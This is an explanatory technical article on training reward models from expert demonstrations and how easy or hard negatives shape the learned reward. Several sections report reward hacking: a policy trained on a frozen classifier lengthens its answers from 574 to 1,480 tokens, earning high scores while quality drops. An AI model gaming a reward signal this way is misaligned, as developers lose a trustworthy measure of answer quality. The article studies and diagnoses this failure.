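# How hard should the negatives be? Choosing the model that supplies bad examples when a reward model is trained on expert demonstrations

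## What is a negative, and what makes one easy or hard?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to track how good the answer is. Developers of large language models use these numbers to pick among answers or to train a model further. They usually build a reward model from preference labels, which a person or another model produces by reading two answers to the same prompt and marking the better one. These labels are expensive and often noisy. Developers can instead start with only *demonstrations*, which are prompts paired with answers from an expert, either a person or a stronger language model. Because demonstrations include no worse answers for comparison, developers have some other language model answer the same prompts, treat its answers as the worse ones, and train the reward model to score the expert's answers higher.

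A *negative* is an answer in that second role, and the *generator* is the model that writes it. The *policy* is the language model that developers want to improve with the reward. It often begins as a *base model* and then goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of the expert's answers token by token and produces the *SFT model*. Papers sometimes use "base" for a model trained only on raw text and sometimes for one that already follows instructions, and the two write very different negatives. The generator can be any of these models, including the policy itself, or an unrelated one.

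Take the prompt "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" and suppose the expert answered "Six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water to stop the cooking." Here are three invented negatives:

- A small model writes "Boil the egg. The egg should boil until the egg is boiled."
- A base model without instruction training writes "How long should I boil an egg for a hard yolk? How long do I poach an egg?"
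- An SFT model writes "Ten minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water to stop the cooking."

A reward model could separate the expert from the small model by counting repeated words, and from the base model just by detecting question marks, without any knowledge of eggs. The SFT model's answer matches the expert's in length, tone and layout and differs by only one word, so the reward model has to learn something about cooking times, such as that ten minutes gives a firm yolk. But the SFT model might just as well have written "six minutes", and then training would lower the score of a correct answer because it came from the SFT model instead of the expert.

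### Two losses and what they converge to

One standard recipe trains a classifier. Let D(x, y) be its estimate of the probability that answer y to prompt x came from the expert. Training maximises

mean of log D(x, y) over demonstrations + mean of log(1 − D(x, y)) over negatives,

which is binary cross-entropy with the sign flipped. The other recipe gives each answer a score r(x, y) and works on pairs. With y⁺ for the demonstration and y⁻ for the negative, training maximises

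mean of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference inside the brackets is the *margin*. Developers use this pairwise logistic loss, known as the Bradley–Terry loss, on human preference labels. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies it without those labels, treating the demonstration as preferred and the current policy's answer as rejected.

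It is easy to work out what a perfect classifier would do. Write E(y|x) for the probability that the expert gives answer y, and G(y|x) for the generator's probability of the same answer. With equal weight on both sources, each answer contributes E log D + G log(1 − D) to the objective, and setting the derivative to zero gives D = E / (E + G). Then

log D − log(1 − D) = log(E / G).

The left-hand side is the classifier's *logit*, a neural network's raw output before the sigmoid σ turns it into a probability. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, use this logit as the reward. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, note that the best score under the pairwise loss also ranks answers by log(E / G). The pairwise loss doesn't fix the overall level of the scores for each prompt, since adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change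 the margin between them.

So the reward is high for answers that the expert gives more often than the generator does. An answer that both give equally often gets zero, however good it is. The generator sits in the denominator, and changing it changes the reward. Invented numbers for the egg prompt show by how much:

| Advice in the answer | Expert | SFT model | Reward, SFT model as generator | Small model | Reward, small model as generator |
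|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes | 90% | 60% | 0.4 | 0.1% | 6.8 |
| Ten minutes | 1% | 30% | −3.4 | 0.1% | 2.3 |

The ten-minute answer earns a penalty in one case and a bonus in the other, even though the expert and the egg are the same. A perfect classifier would still rank the six-minute answer above the ten-minute one in both cases. But a real classifier learns from a finite sample, and only one in a thousand of the small model's answers would be a fluent ten-minute answer that it could learn to score lower.

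Sun and van der Schaar give another argument for the logit, deriving it from the aim of bringing the policy's answers close to the expert's by minimising the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(policy probability / expert probability). Nobody can compute the expert's probability of a given answer, but if the policy is also the generator, the logit estimates that log ratio with its sign reversed, so raising the average logit lowers the divergence. The argument holds only while the generator matches the current policy, and each training step moves the policy away from the generator.

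### How developers use the reward

The simplest use of a reward model is *best-of-N*, which samples N answers from one model, scores them all and keeps the top one, without changing any weights. Only the order of the scores matters here. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) use this point to argue for plain classifiers, which can order answers correctly without the pairwise model's assumptions.

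The other use is reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes answers, receives their rewards and shifts towards whatever scored well. Left alone, it would drift to any odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty and maximise

mean reward of the policy's answers − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

The reference is a frozen model, usually the SFT model, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from it. For β = 1, Zeng and colleagues show that the best policy writes each answer with probability proportional to the reference's probability times e^r. If r is log(E / G) and the same model serves as generator and reference, the reference's probability cancels with G, leaving the expert's own distribution. With a different generator, they don't cancel. In the egg example, an SFT reference combined with a reward trained against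 the small model would favour six minutes over ten by 180 to 1, while the expert's own odds are 90 to 1. These results assume a perfect classifier, so they describe the objective's optimum rather than predict the outcome of a training run.

Some methods use log D or −log(1 − D) as the reward instead of the logit. All three rise with D, so best-of-N picks the same answer with any of them. In reinforcement learning, the size of the differences in reward also matters. When D goes from 0.9 to 0.99, the logit rises by about 2.4 and log D by only about 0.1, so a policy trained on log D gains little reward for improving answers that already look like the expert's.

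### Where the method comes from

The idea predates language models and comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of choosing among them. One early approach looked for a reward under which the demonstrations beat every other policy by a wide margin. Maximum-entropy methods, from 2008 onwards, resolved this ambiguity by assuming that the probability of the expert's behaviour rises exponentially with its reward.

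Many of these algorithms solved a whole reinforcement learning problem inside each update of the reward. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) objected to the computation this required and to learning a reward first, since the real goal was usually a policy that acts like the expert. Their method, GAIL, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and a second learns to tell them from real data. GAIL alternates between training a classifier to separate the expert's actions from the learner's and training the learner to fool it. (The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) writes GAIL's objective with the classifier output D high for the *learner's* samples, the reverse of the convention here.) If the procedure reaches equilibrium, the classifier outputs 0.5 everywhere, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains, because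 nothing distinguishes the learner from the expert. The policy is the generator in GAIL, so the negatives come closer to the demonstrations as the policy improves.

Language-model researchers took up this idea in earnest in 2024. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, started from a different formulation, a search for the reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations most likely. They proved it equivalent to a problem that contrasts the reward of an expert answer with that of an answer from the policy. They also trained models on only the preferred answers from a public set of human preferences, then compared the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Models trained with their two reward-learning methods gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data tended to favour the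 rejected answer. So a contrast with the model's own writing can carry some information about human preferences, at least on that dataset.

Sun and van der Schaar dropped the adversarial loop in their 2024 experiments because it was too unstable and took too much computation. To study which pairs of sources the reward model should learn from, they trained it once and froze it. Zeng and colleagues kept the loop. In their summarisation experiment, the "expert" was a 6.9-billion-parameter language model already trained on human preferences, and the policy, a 1-billion-parameter model, supplied the negatives. In each round, they paired the large model's summaries with new ones from the small model, retrained the reward model, and then retrained the policy. GPT-4o judged the small model's summaries better than the large model's 24% of the time after fine-tuning alone and 33% of the time after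 the loop.

Among more recent systems, RARO (2025) trains a policy together with a critic that compares expert and policy answers to reasoning problems, and VARL (2026) adds a demonstration classifier to rewards from an automatic checker. A third, from Wiliński and colleagues, restricts its classifier to eight measured features of an answer, including its length and a helpfulness score from another model, so that a developer can see what the reward depends on.

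### Who wrote it, and how good it is

In all of these systems, the label depends only on where the answer came from, and nobody has read the negative and judged it worse. Sun and van der Schaar warn that a classifier that picks up subtle differences between two models, such as frequent use of certain verbs or formats, gives no useful signal for improving either model.

Results from Wiliński and colleagues show how far recognising the expert can differ from judging answers. They trained one classifier on answers addressed to adults and another on answers addressed to children, with GPT-5.1 as the expert and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B as the generator. On new prompts, the classifiers reached an AUC of 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children. (AUC is the chance that a random demonstration scores above a random negative, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.) They then sampled 16 answers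 per prompt from GPT-OSS-20B and had a language model judge compare the top-scoring answer with another picked at random. Leaving out ties, the top-scoring answer won 54.1% of the time for adults, which is within the range of chance, and 62.7% for children. The 16 candidates were fairly similar, which probably explains part of the shortfall. But best-of-N also requires ranking answers by the same author, which the classifiers were not trained to do.

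People tend to conflate four things when they call negatives "strong" or "weak". Generator strength is how well a model answers on average. The quality gap is how much worse a particular negative is than the demonstration, and measuring it requires a judge. *Source cues* are features such as length, format or favorite phrases that show who wrote an answer but not how good it is. The margin is the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers, so it changes during training. Almost every margin is near zero before the first update, but a few hundred steps later the small model's answer about boiling an egg may score many points below the expert's.

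A negative can be easy or hard to tell from the expert's answer regardless of how much worse it is. If a strong model opens every answer with a heading and the expert never does, the reward model can easily tell their answers apart, even though they may be equally good. A weak model can copy the expert's layout but get one fact wrong, which makes its answer much worse while leaving hardly any cue to distinguish it.

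"Easy" and "hard" are best used only to describe the margin. An *easy negative* is one that the reward model already scores far below the demonstration. A *hard negative* is worse than the demonstration, but the reward model scores it close to the demonstration or above it. The training data contain no judgement of whether a negative is actually worse. A generator almost as good as the expert writes *near-expert negatives*, and some of those will be *false negatives*, which are as good as the demonstration or better. The reward model can give a false negative the same score as a hard one. For example, the wrong answer "ten minutes" and a rewording of the expert's "six minutes" may both score slightly below the expert's answer, and the loss pushes both scores down.

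## How does the difficulty of negatives change what the reward model learns?

A pair counts for less and less in training as its margin grows. Write m for the margin. The pairwise loss is −log σ(m), whose slope with respect to m is −σ(−m), so one step of gradient descent on the pair moves the reward model's parameters along

σ(−m) × (∇r(x, y⁺) − ∇r(x, y⁻)),

where ∇r is the change in parameters that raises an answer's score fastest. The bracket gives the direction of the step, and σ(−m) is the pair's weight:

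| Margin m | −2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight σ(−m) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.007 |

One pair at margin 0 has as much weight as 75 pairs at margin 5. In a batch with 90 pairs at margin 5 and ten at margin 0, those ten supply 89% of the total weight. The classifier's cross-entropy loss also gives easy examples little weight, but it weights each answer separately. If D is the probability the classifier assigns to an answer being the expert's, a demonstration has weight 1 − D and a negative has weight D. A negative with a 1% chance of being the expert's, according to the classifier, therefore has a weight of only 0.01.

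The weight never quite reaches zero, so margins go on growing. But with a fixed step size, each further point of margin takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. (Optimisers such as Adam rescale their steps by the recent size of the gradient, so training on easy pairs alone doesn't stall as completely as the formula suggests.)

A small gradient does no harm if the reward model reached its large margins by learning what makes an answer good, but if it used a shortcut, little gradient remains for learning anything else. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) describes an extreme case from image modelling, in which a classifier that has to separate images from pure noise can become very accurate without learning anything meaningful about images. Its weights then practically stop updating. The same would happen to a reward model that separated the answers in the egg example by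 spotting the base model's question marks.

### When the generator is close to the expert

To see where training ends up, take two answers a and b to the same prompt, one from each source. The odds that a is the expert's are E(a)G(b) to E(b)G(a), and the best margin is the logarithm of those odds:

log(E(a)/G(a)) − log(E(b)/G(b)).

When the SFT model generates the negatives in the egg example, the expert advises six minutes and the SFT model advises ten in 27% of pairs (0.9 × 0.3). The reverse happens in 0.6% of pairs (0.01 × 0.6). So among pairs that contain one answer of each kind, the demonstration gives the bad advice in 1 of 46, and the best margin is log 45, or 3.8.

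If the generator improves until it gives every answer exactly as often as the expert does, the odds become even for every pair. The pairwise reward is then the same for all answers to a given prompt, so best-of-N chooses at random.

The same result has a simpler form as a formula for noisy labels. Take a group of pairs that look alike to the reward model, and suppose that in a share ε of them the better answer is the generator's. If m is the margin in favour of the better answer, training maximises

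(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m).

The slope is (1 − ε)σ(−m) − εσ(m), which is zero when σ(m) = 1 − ε, so the best margin is log((1 − ε)/ε).

| Share of pairs the wrong way round | 5% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best margin | 2.94 | 1.39 | 0.41 | 0 |

At that optimum, the few reversed pairs have the same total weight as all the correctly ordered pairs. With ε at 5%, each correctly ordered pair has a weight of 0.05 and each reversed pair a weight of 0.95.

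Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive a more general version for ordinary preference data. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the same logistic loss to the policy itself and so needs no separate reward model. Let η be the chance that a clean label favours the first answer. Noise flips a label that favours the first answer with probability ε₀, and one that favours the second with probability ε₁. The observed chance is then q = (1 − ε₀)η + ε₁(1 − η), and the best margin is log(q/(1 − q)). If η is 0.9 and noise flips a fifth of the labels in each direction, q is 0.74 and the best margin drops from 2.20 to 1.05. *ROPO* (2024) includes a matching theorem that a flip rate below one half pulls the learned probability towards 0.5 but not past it.

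With unlimited data, reversed pairs would only shrink the margins, and best-of-N would still pick the right answers. But real datasets are finite, and distinguishing a 40% share of reversed pairs from 50%, at two standard errors, takes about 100 comparable pairs. For a 49% share, it takes about 10,000. A large reward model can also memorise individual pairs, including the reversed ones, and give each a wide margin that doesn't generalise.

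When an annotator mislabels a preference pair, the pair still has a correct ranking, but many near-expert pairs have none because the two answers are equally good. *PLC-DPO* (2026) therefore treats flipped labels and ties as separate cases, and notes that in DPO both directly produce a gradient on the policy.

### When the generator is far from the expert

When the generator's distribution is far from the experts', the reward model has to learn a large log ratio between them, and classifiers estimate large ratios badly. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. The classifier is almost perfectly accurate, yet its estimate of the ratio is poor. They observed this whenever the KL divergence between the two distributions exceeded about 20 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms).

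They drew 10,000 samples from a very narrow bell curve and 10,000 from a wide one, then fitted a classifier with the right mathematical form and only one unknown parameter, which they found by grid search. The fitted value was still far from the true one, and such a simple setup leaves few other explanations for the error. When they varied the sample size, increasing the data exponentially reduced the error only linearly.

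*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) explains how this can happen with two bell curves of unit variance centred on k and −k. The true log ratio at z is 2kz, so a classifier should give z a weight of 2k, the gap between the means. But if every sample from one source lies above zero and every sample from the other lies below, the fitted weight grows without limit. With k = 5 and 1,000 samples from each source, the samples separate this way more than 99% of the time, although the true weight is 10.

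Rhodes and colleagues found the 20-nat figure on other kinds of data, so it does not establish a threshold for language models. But the divergence between two models can easily reach 20 nats on text, because it adds up over the tokens of an answer. An average of 0.1 nats per token gives 20 nats over 200 tokens.

Rhodes and colleagues' remedy is to place intermediate distributions between the two sources and add up the log ratios of neighbours. The same identity shows what a reward trained against a weak generator consists of:

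log(expert / small model) = log(expert / SFT model) + log(SFT model / small model).

The six-minute answer's reward of 6.8 in the egg example splits into 0.4 and 6.4, and the ten-minute answer's 2.3 splits into −3.4 and 5.7. The second term rewards fluent advice about eggs of either kind, and it is the larger part of both scores. Only the first term contains information about cooking times, and a small relative error in the total could obscure it.

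The number of negatives matters less than their difficulty. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) corrects for unequal sample sizes by multiplying the classifier's odds by the number of negatives per demonstration. For a perfect classifier, using four negatives per demonstration therefore lowers every logit by log 4 and leaves the ranking unchanged. The paper also cites numerical evidence that density ratios estimated with real classifiers can be severely biased when sample sizes are unequal or the demonstrations and negatives hardly overlap.

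### An example with two features

Density ratios alone don't show whether the reward tracks quality. For that, here is an invented example in which each answer is just two numbers, a source cue and a quality. Think of the cue as length. Among the answers of any one writer, the two numbers are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The expert and the generator differ only in their averages, by a cue gap d_c and a quality gap d_q. Then

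log(E/G) = d_c × cue + d_q × quality + constant,

so the best weights are the gaps themselves. If L = √(d_c² + d_q²), the AUC is Φ(L/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Among answers by one model, the reward's correlation with quality is d_q/L. This correlation decides how well best-of-N works. Picking the top-scoring answer of 16 raises average quality by the correlation times 1.77 standard deviations.

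| Cue gap | Quality gap | AUC | Correlation with quality | Quality gained by best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

The generator in the first row is much worse than the expert, and the reward model separates their answers almost perfectly. But it has mostly learned the cue, so its scores are a poor guide to which of two answers by the same model is better. In the second row, the generator writes in nearly the expert's style but less well. The reward model makes many more mistakes about who wrote each answer, but it is about three times as useful for best-of-N.

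The third generator is nearly as good as the expert. The remaining cue gap is small, but it is still four times the quality gap. Sampling error is also a problem. With 1,000 answers each from the expert and the generator, the standard error of each gap is √(2/1,000), or about 0.045, which is nearly as large as the quality gap. In roughly 13% of such datasets, the estimated weight on quality would be negative, so the reward would favour worse answers. More data would fix this, but the correlation would still be only 0.24. In the first row, sampling error is negligible, so more data wouldn't help.

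A moderate AUC can still come with a poor reward, although these three rows might suggest otherwise. A generator with a cue gap of 0.6 and a quality gap of 0.2 also gives an AUC of 0.67, but its reward correlates only 0.32 with quality, no better than in the first row. Its gaps are five times smaller than in that row, which makes the negatives much harder but doesn't change the direction of the reward. The AUC depends on the overall size of the gaps, while the correlation depends only on their ratio. Harder negatives therefore help here if they shrink the cue gap by a larger factor than the quality gap.

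It is an open question whether fine-tuning does that in this setting. Sun and van der Schaar expected the opposite when the expert is a different kind of model from the policy. They argued that fine-tuning brings the policy closer to the expert in quality but leaves differences in wording and format. They therefore expected a reward model trained on demonstrations against SFT answers to be even more prone to reward hacking, where a policy earns high scores without writing better answers. Their alternative uses SFT answers as positives and the initial model's answers as negatives, with no demonstrations in this step. Both sets of answers then come from closely related models, which in the example would keep the cue gap small and preserve much of the quality gap.

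The order in which the reward model learns features makes easy negatives even worse. Suppose it has learned the best weight for the cue but nothing yet about quality. With a cue gap of 3, the average pair weight σ(−m) has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.026. With a cue gap of 0.2, it is still 0.49. The gradient on quality is this weight times the quality gap, which gives 0.026 in the first row and 0.29 in the second. The reward model therefore learns quality about 11 times as fast from the second generator, even though that generator's quality gap is smaller. In this simple linear model, training on the first generator would eventually reach its optimum, but developers usually train reward models for only a few passes over the data.

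Cue and quality are rarely independent in practice. If the cue is length and its correlation with quality is 0.5, the best weights for gaps of 3 in length and 1 in quality become 3.33 for length and −0.67 for quality. The reward still correlates 0.33 with quality overall, because length predicts quality, but it prefers the worse of two answers of equal length.

### The inverse-RL gradient

The negatives discussed so far come from a fixed generator. Li and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues use maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations most likely. In this method, the negatives follow from its derivation.

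For any β, the best policy for a reward r under the KL penalty is

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, the paper that introduced RARO, prove this by rewriting the objective for one prompt as −β × KL(π ‖ π_r) + β log Z(x). The second term doesn't depend on the policy, and the first is at its maximum, zero, when π equals π_r.

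The log-probability of a demonstration y is therefore

log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

The first term doesn't depend on the reward's parameters. The second has gradient ∇r/β. For the third, Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y′|x) exp(r(x, y′)/β) over all answers y′, so differentiating its logarithm gives

∇ log Z(x) = sum over y′ of π_r(y′|x) × ∇r(x, y′)/β,

which is the average of ∇r under π_r, divided by β. Putting the terms together, the gradient of the average log-likelihood is

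(1/β) × (mean of ∇r over demonstrations − mean of ∇r over answers from π_r).

The answers from π_r serve as negatives. There is no factor σ(−m) here, so a pair's margin doesn't reduce its influence. Instead, the margin affects how often an answer appears as a negative, because π_r generates high-scoring answers more often than the reference does.

One way to approximate the second mean is to train a policy on the current reward and sample from it. Another is to sample from the reference and give each answer a weight proportional to exp(r/β). For four reference answers with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the weights are:

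| β | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

At β = 1, the top answer gets nearly two thirds of the weight. If it is worse than the demonstration, it is a hard negative, and lowering its score corrects a mistake.

Research on contrastive learning, which trains models to place matching items close together and other items apart, arrived at similar weights. *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2020) also controls hardness with a parameter called β, but there a *larger* value means harder negatives, and as β grows toward infinity only the worst case remains. *Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation* (2021) gives a reason to prefer hard negatives. Training on a few sampled negatives gives a biased estimate of the gradient over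 all candidates, and choosing negatives according to the model's own probabilities can be seen as an attempt to reduce that bias. However, in simulations for *Towards Better Understanding of Contrastive Sentence Representation Learning* (2024), exponential weights fell almost entirely on the single hardest negative.

### Reweighting and the reward it depends on

Reweighting changes the negatives, so it matters whether developers use them in the inverse-RL gradient or to train a new classifier. Go back to the two-feature example with gaps of 3 and 1, and let the reference also be the generator. Multiplying its distribution by exp(r/β) moves the average cue and quality by the reward's weights divided by β. Three choices of reward and β leave very different gaps for a new classifier:

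| Reward used for reweighting | β | Cue gap left | Quality gap left | New classifier's correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × cue | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 × cue | 0.5 | −3 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 3 × cue + quality | 1 | 0 | 0 | none: the reward is constant |

In the first row, selecting negatives with a reward that measures only the cue gives ideal ones, because they match the demonstrations on the cue but are still worse. With a smaller β, the negatives have more of the cue than the demonstrations do, so the new classifier learns to penalise the cue. The last row starts from the best possible reward, and reweighting turns the generator's distribution into the expert's, so a new classifier has nothing left to learn.

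The inverse-RL gradient doesn't have this last problem. When the reweighted negatives match the demonstrations, the two means cancel, so the gradient is zero and the reward stops changing. With a fully flexible reward, the reward at that point is r = β log(E/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. At β = 1, a perfect classifier trained against the reference learns this same reward, so training with hard negatives takes different steps but reaches the same result.

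In practice, Zeng and colleagues use the pairwise loss instead of the exact gradient. This brings back the factor σ(−m), which pulls the reward towards a constant once the policy matches the expert, because each answer is then equally likely to appear as the demonstration or the negative. The pull may matter little if training stops after a few rounds, well before the policy gets that close. In the version of their method without a separate reward model, Li and colleagues also pass the difference between the two answers through a logistic function, partly to stop log-likelihoods from growing too large.

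Training often corrects an error in the reward, as long as the reference model produces the answers that the error affects. If the reward overrates length, the longest reference answers get the most weight, and training lowers their scores until the weighted negatives are no longer than the demonstrations. This only works if developers recompute the weights as the reward changes. Weighting also can't add answers that are missing from the sample, so it can't correct errors about them. In the egg example, a sample of 100 answers from the small model has a 90% chance of containing no fluent ten-minute answer.

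Reweighting works poorly with small samples, even when the reference model can produce the right answers. With one sample per prompt and weights normalised within the prompt, the weight is always 1, so reweighting does nothing. Moving the average cue by three standard deviations, as in the first row of the last table, means relying on answers near the new average. Only about 1 in 740 reference answers lies beyond that average, so a sample of 1,000 is in effect a sample of only a few.

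Sampling from a trained policy avoids this loss, but the samples go out of date as the reward changes. Li and colleagues prove that their method still converges to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, when it reuses each batch of policy samples for many updates, as long as the number of fresh batches also grows. They suspect that generating new samples more often adds variance, and they recommend about five rounds of generation as a default.

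False negatives are harmless in the exact gradient. If the current policy answers "six minutes" 95% of the time and the expert does so 90% of the time, the updates that lower that answer's score slightly outnumber those that raise it until the two frequencies match. But a dataset with one demonstration per prompt doesn't contain the expert's other wordings. A correct rewording of "six minutes" may be the highest-scoring and most heavily weighted negative, with no matching demonstration to raise its score again. *Hard Negative Sampling via Regularized Optimal Transport for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) describes the same trade-off in contrastive learning, where the negatives that offer the most contrast are also liable to be positives.

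Limiting the range of the reward reduces some of this damage. Li and colleagues give an example with one prompt, three possible answers that are equally likely under the reference, and a single demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning puts all the probability on the demonstrated answer. If the reward must stay between 0 and R, the best policy under the inverse-RL objective gives that answer a probability of e^(R/β) / (2 + e^(R/β)). With R/β = 3, this is 91%, which leaves 9% for the other two answers, which might be just as good.

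## What goes wrong when negatives are too easy to tell from the expert?

The two-feature example predicted that easy negatives would produce a reward model that recognises the expert almost perfectly and judges answers badly. Testing this on language models is easier with a reward model simple enough to inspect. Wiliński and colleagues built one called PARED, short for Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations. Its classifier never sees the text of an answer, only eight numbers computed from it:

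- two ratings from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, which come from the language model Gemma 3 27B and which the developers divide by ten
- five topic shares, from a model that groups words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of the answer belongs to each group
- the answer's length in tokens, divided by 2,048

The classifier is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, which makes 44 weights for each audience. The reward is log D.

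### Recognising the expert and ranking answers

This classifier distinguished GPT-5.1's answers from GPT-OSS-20B's with AUCs of 0.833 and 0.910 but did little to improve best-of-16 selection. Pooled over both audiences, the answer it chose beat another random candidate only 58.2% of the time. If scores and quality follow normal distributions, as in the two-feature example, a correlation of about 0.16 between them would produce that win rate. The true correlation is probably somewhat higher because the judge also makes errors.

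Some of the classifier's success probably came from the prompts. Wiliński and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to be as verbose as usual and, when addressing children, to explain things thoroughly. For the 16 candidates, they told GPT-OSS-20B to write one short paragraph, or else two very short ones or a few bullet points. If the classifier's training negatives came from the same template as the candidates, as seems likely, length and layout would have identified the generator regardless of its ability.

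They also ran a control in which GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the expert prompt and one with a neutral prompt. The AUC, pooled over audiences, was 0.676, compared with 0.875 when GPT-OSS-20B wrote the negatives. In the normal model, the distance between the two sources shrinks from 1.63 standard deviations to 0.65, so most of the separation depended on having two different models. Some of the lost separation was a real difference in quality, since GPT-5.1 is the stronger model, but the control can't show how much.

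The pairwise loss gives another reason to expect poor rankings. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) proves that if the average score of a group of answers by the same generator is held fixed, the loss is lowest when all the scores are equal. This is because the loss is a convex function of each answer's score. The paper also shows in a toy example that noise easily changes the ranking when scores are nearly equal. The generator's answers get different scores only because some have more of the features that mark the expert.

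This matters for GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in PARED. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the rewards are almost equal, this division turns small reward errors into full-sized updates.

### Training a policy on a frozen reward

A poor ranking can do only limited damage in best-of-N, because every candidate is an answer the model would have written anyway. It can do more damage in reinforcement learning, which lets the policy move towards answers it would never have written before.

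Wiliński and colleagues used the classifier's score to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They started some runs from that base model and others from an SFT model fine-tuned on 4,000 demonstrations. In the frozen runs, they fitted the classifier only once, while in the refitted runs they kept updating it with the policy's latest answers. The table gives measurements from near the end of 1,250 training steps. The distance is the average amount by which the policy's answer lengths would have to change to match the expert's distribution.

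| Starting model | Classifier | Distance from expert lengths, adults / children | AUC, adults / children |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Frozen | 948 / 987 tokens | 0.094 / 0.057 |
| SFT | Refitted | 174 / 133 tokens | 0.546 / 0.533 |
| Base | Frozen | 92 / 53 tokens | 0.567 / 0.657 |
| Base | Refitted | 102 / 39 tokens | 0.647 / 0.722 |

In the frozen run from the SFT model, mean answer length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens. The AUC averaged 0.076 over the two audiences, which means the classifier scored the policy's answers as more expert-like than the expert demonstrations about 92% of the time.

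The answers had become worse. In comparisons by a language model judge, the SFT model beat the base model 79.0% of the time before reinforcement learning, but the policy trained on the frozen reward beat the base model only 58.1% of the time. With refitting, the win rate against the base model was 85.8%, and the mean length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens. The refitted policy also won 84.2% of direct comparisons with the frozen one.

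The classifiers' weights show how much the policy could gain by writing longer answers. For adults, length has a weight of 2.57 and its square 2.75. For children, the weights are 3.75 and 0.88. The score also includes the product of length with each of the two ratings, and in both classifiers helpfulness adds less as the answer gets longer.

Leaving topics aside, lengthening an answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens while its ratings stay at 8 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness raises the classifier's odds that the expert wrote it about sixteenfold for adults and ninefold for children. If the odds start even, the adult reward rises by 0.63. The KL penalty's coefficient was only 0.01, so under the stated objective the policy would have to move 63 nats from the reference model before the penalty cancelled that gain.

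Refitting the reward model removes this incentive to write longer answers once the policy's answers become longer than the expert's, because a longer answer is no longer a sign that the expert wrote it. In each refit, Wiliński and colleagues gave half the weight to the policy's recent answers and their matching demonstrations, and half to the original training data. They kept length as a feature throughout.

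The frozen run that started from the base model didn't fail in the same way. Its answers stayed close to the expert's in length, and the refitted policy beat it in 53.4% of direct comparisons, a margin that could be due to chance. The experiment doesn't show why the starting point mattered so much, and the paper's confidence intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

### Fine-tuned generators leave cues too

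The run that failed started from the SFT model, although one might expect a weak generator to cause this failure. According to the paper's description of the method, the first classifier learns from the reference policy's answers, and the reference policy in that run is the SFT model. These answers were close to the expert's. At the start of the matching refitted run, their lengths were only about 31 tokens from the expert's distribution, and the AUC was 0.522, hardly better than guessing.

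The weights on length are surprisingly large for such a close match. The appendix gives only one set of frozen weights for the two starting models, so those weights may come from a classifier fitted on the base model's answers. If the failed run also used that classifier, the SFT model was exploiting a cue that the classifier had learned from a weaker generator.

That doubt does not apply to an experiment by Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce a larger model's behaviour, and "black-box" means the developers see only the text the larger model produces. GPT-5-Chat was the expert, and the policies were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The reward model reads the whole answer and learns from the pairwise loss.

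For the comparison with a frozen reward, the researchers first fine-tuned the policy on the expert's answers for one epoch. They then trained the reward model for two epochs to tell the fine-tuned policy's answers from the expert's, froze it, and trained the policy on its scores. After about 300 steps, the policy was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the expert's answers averaged 329 tokens on the main test set.

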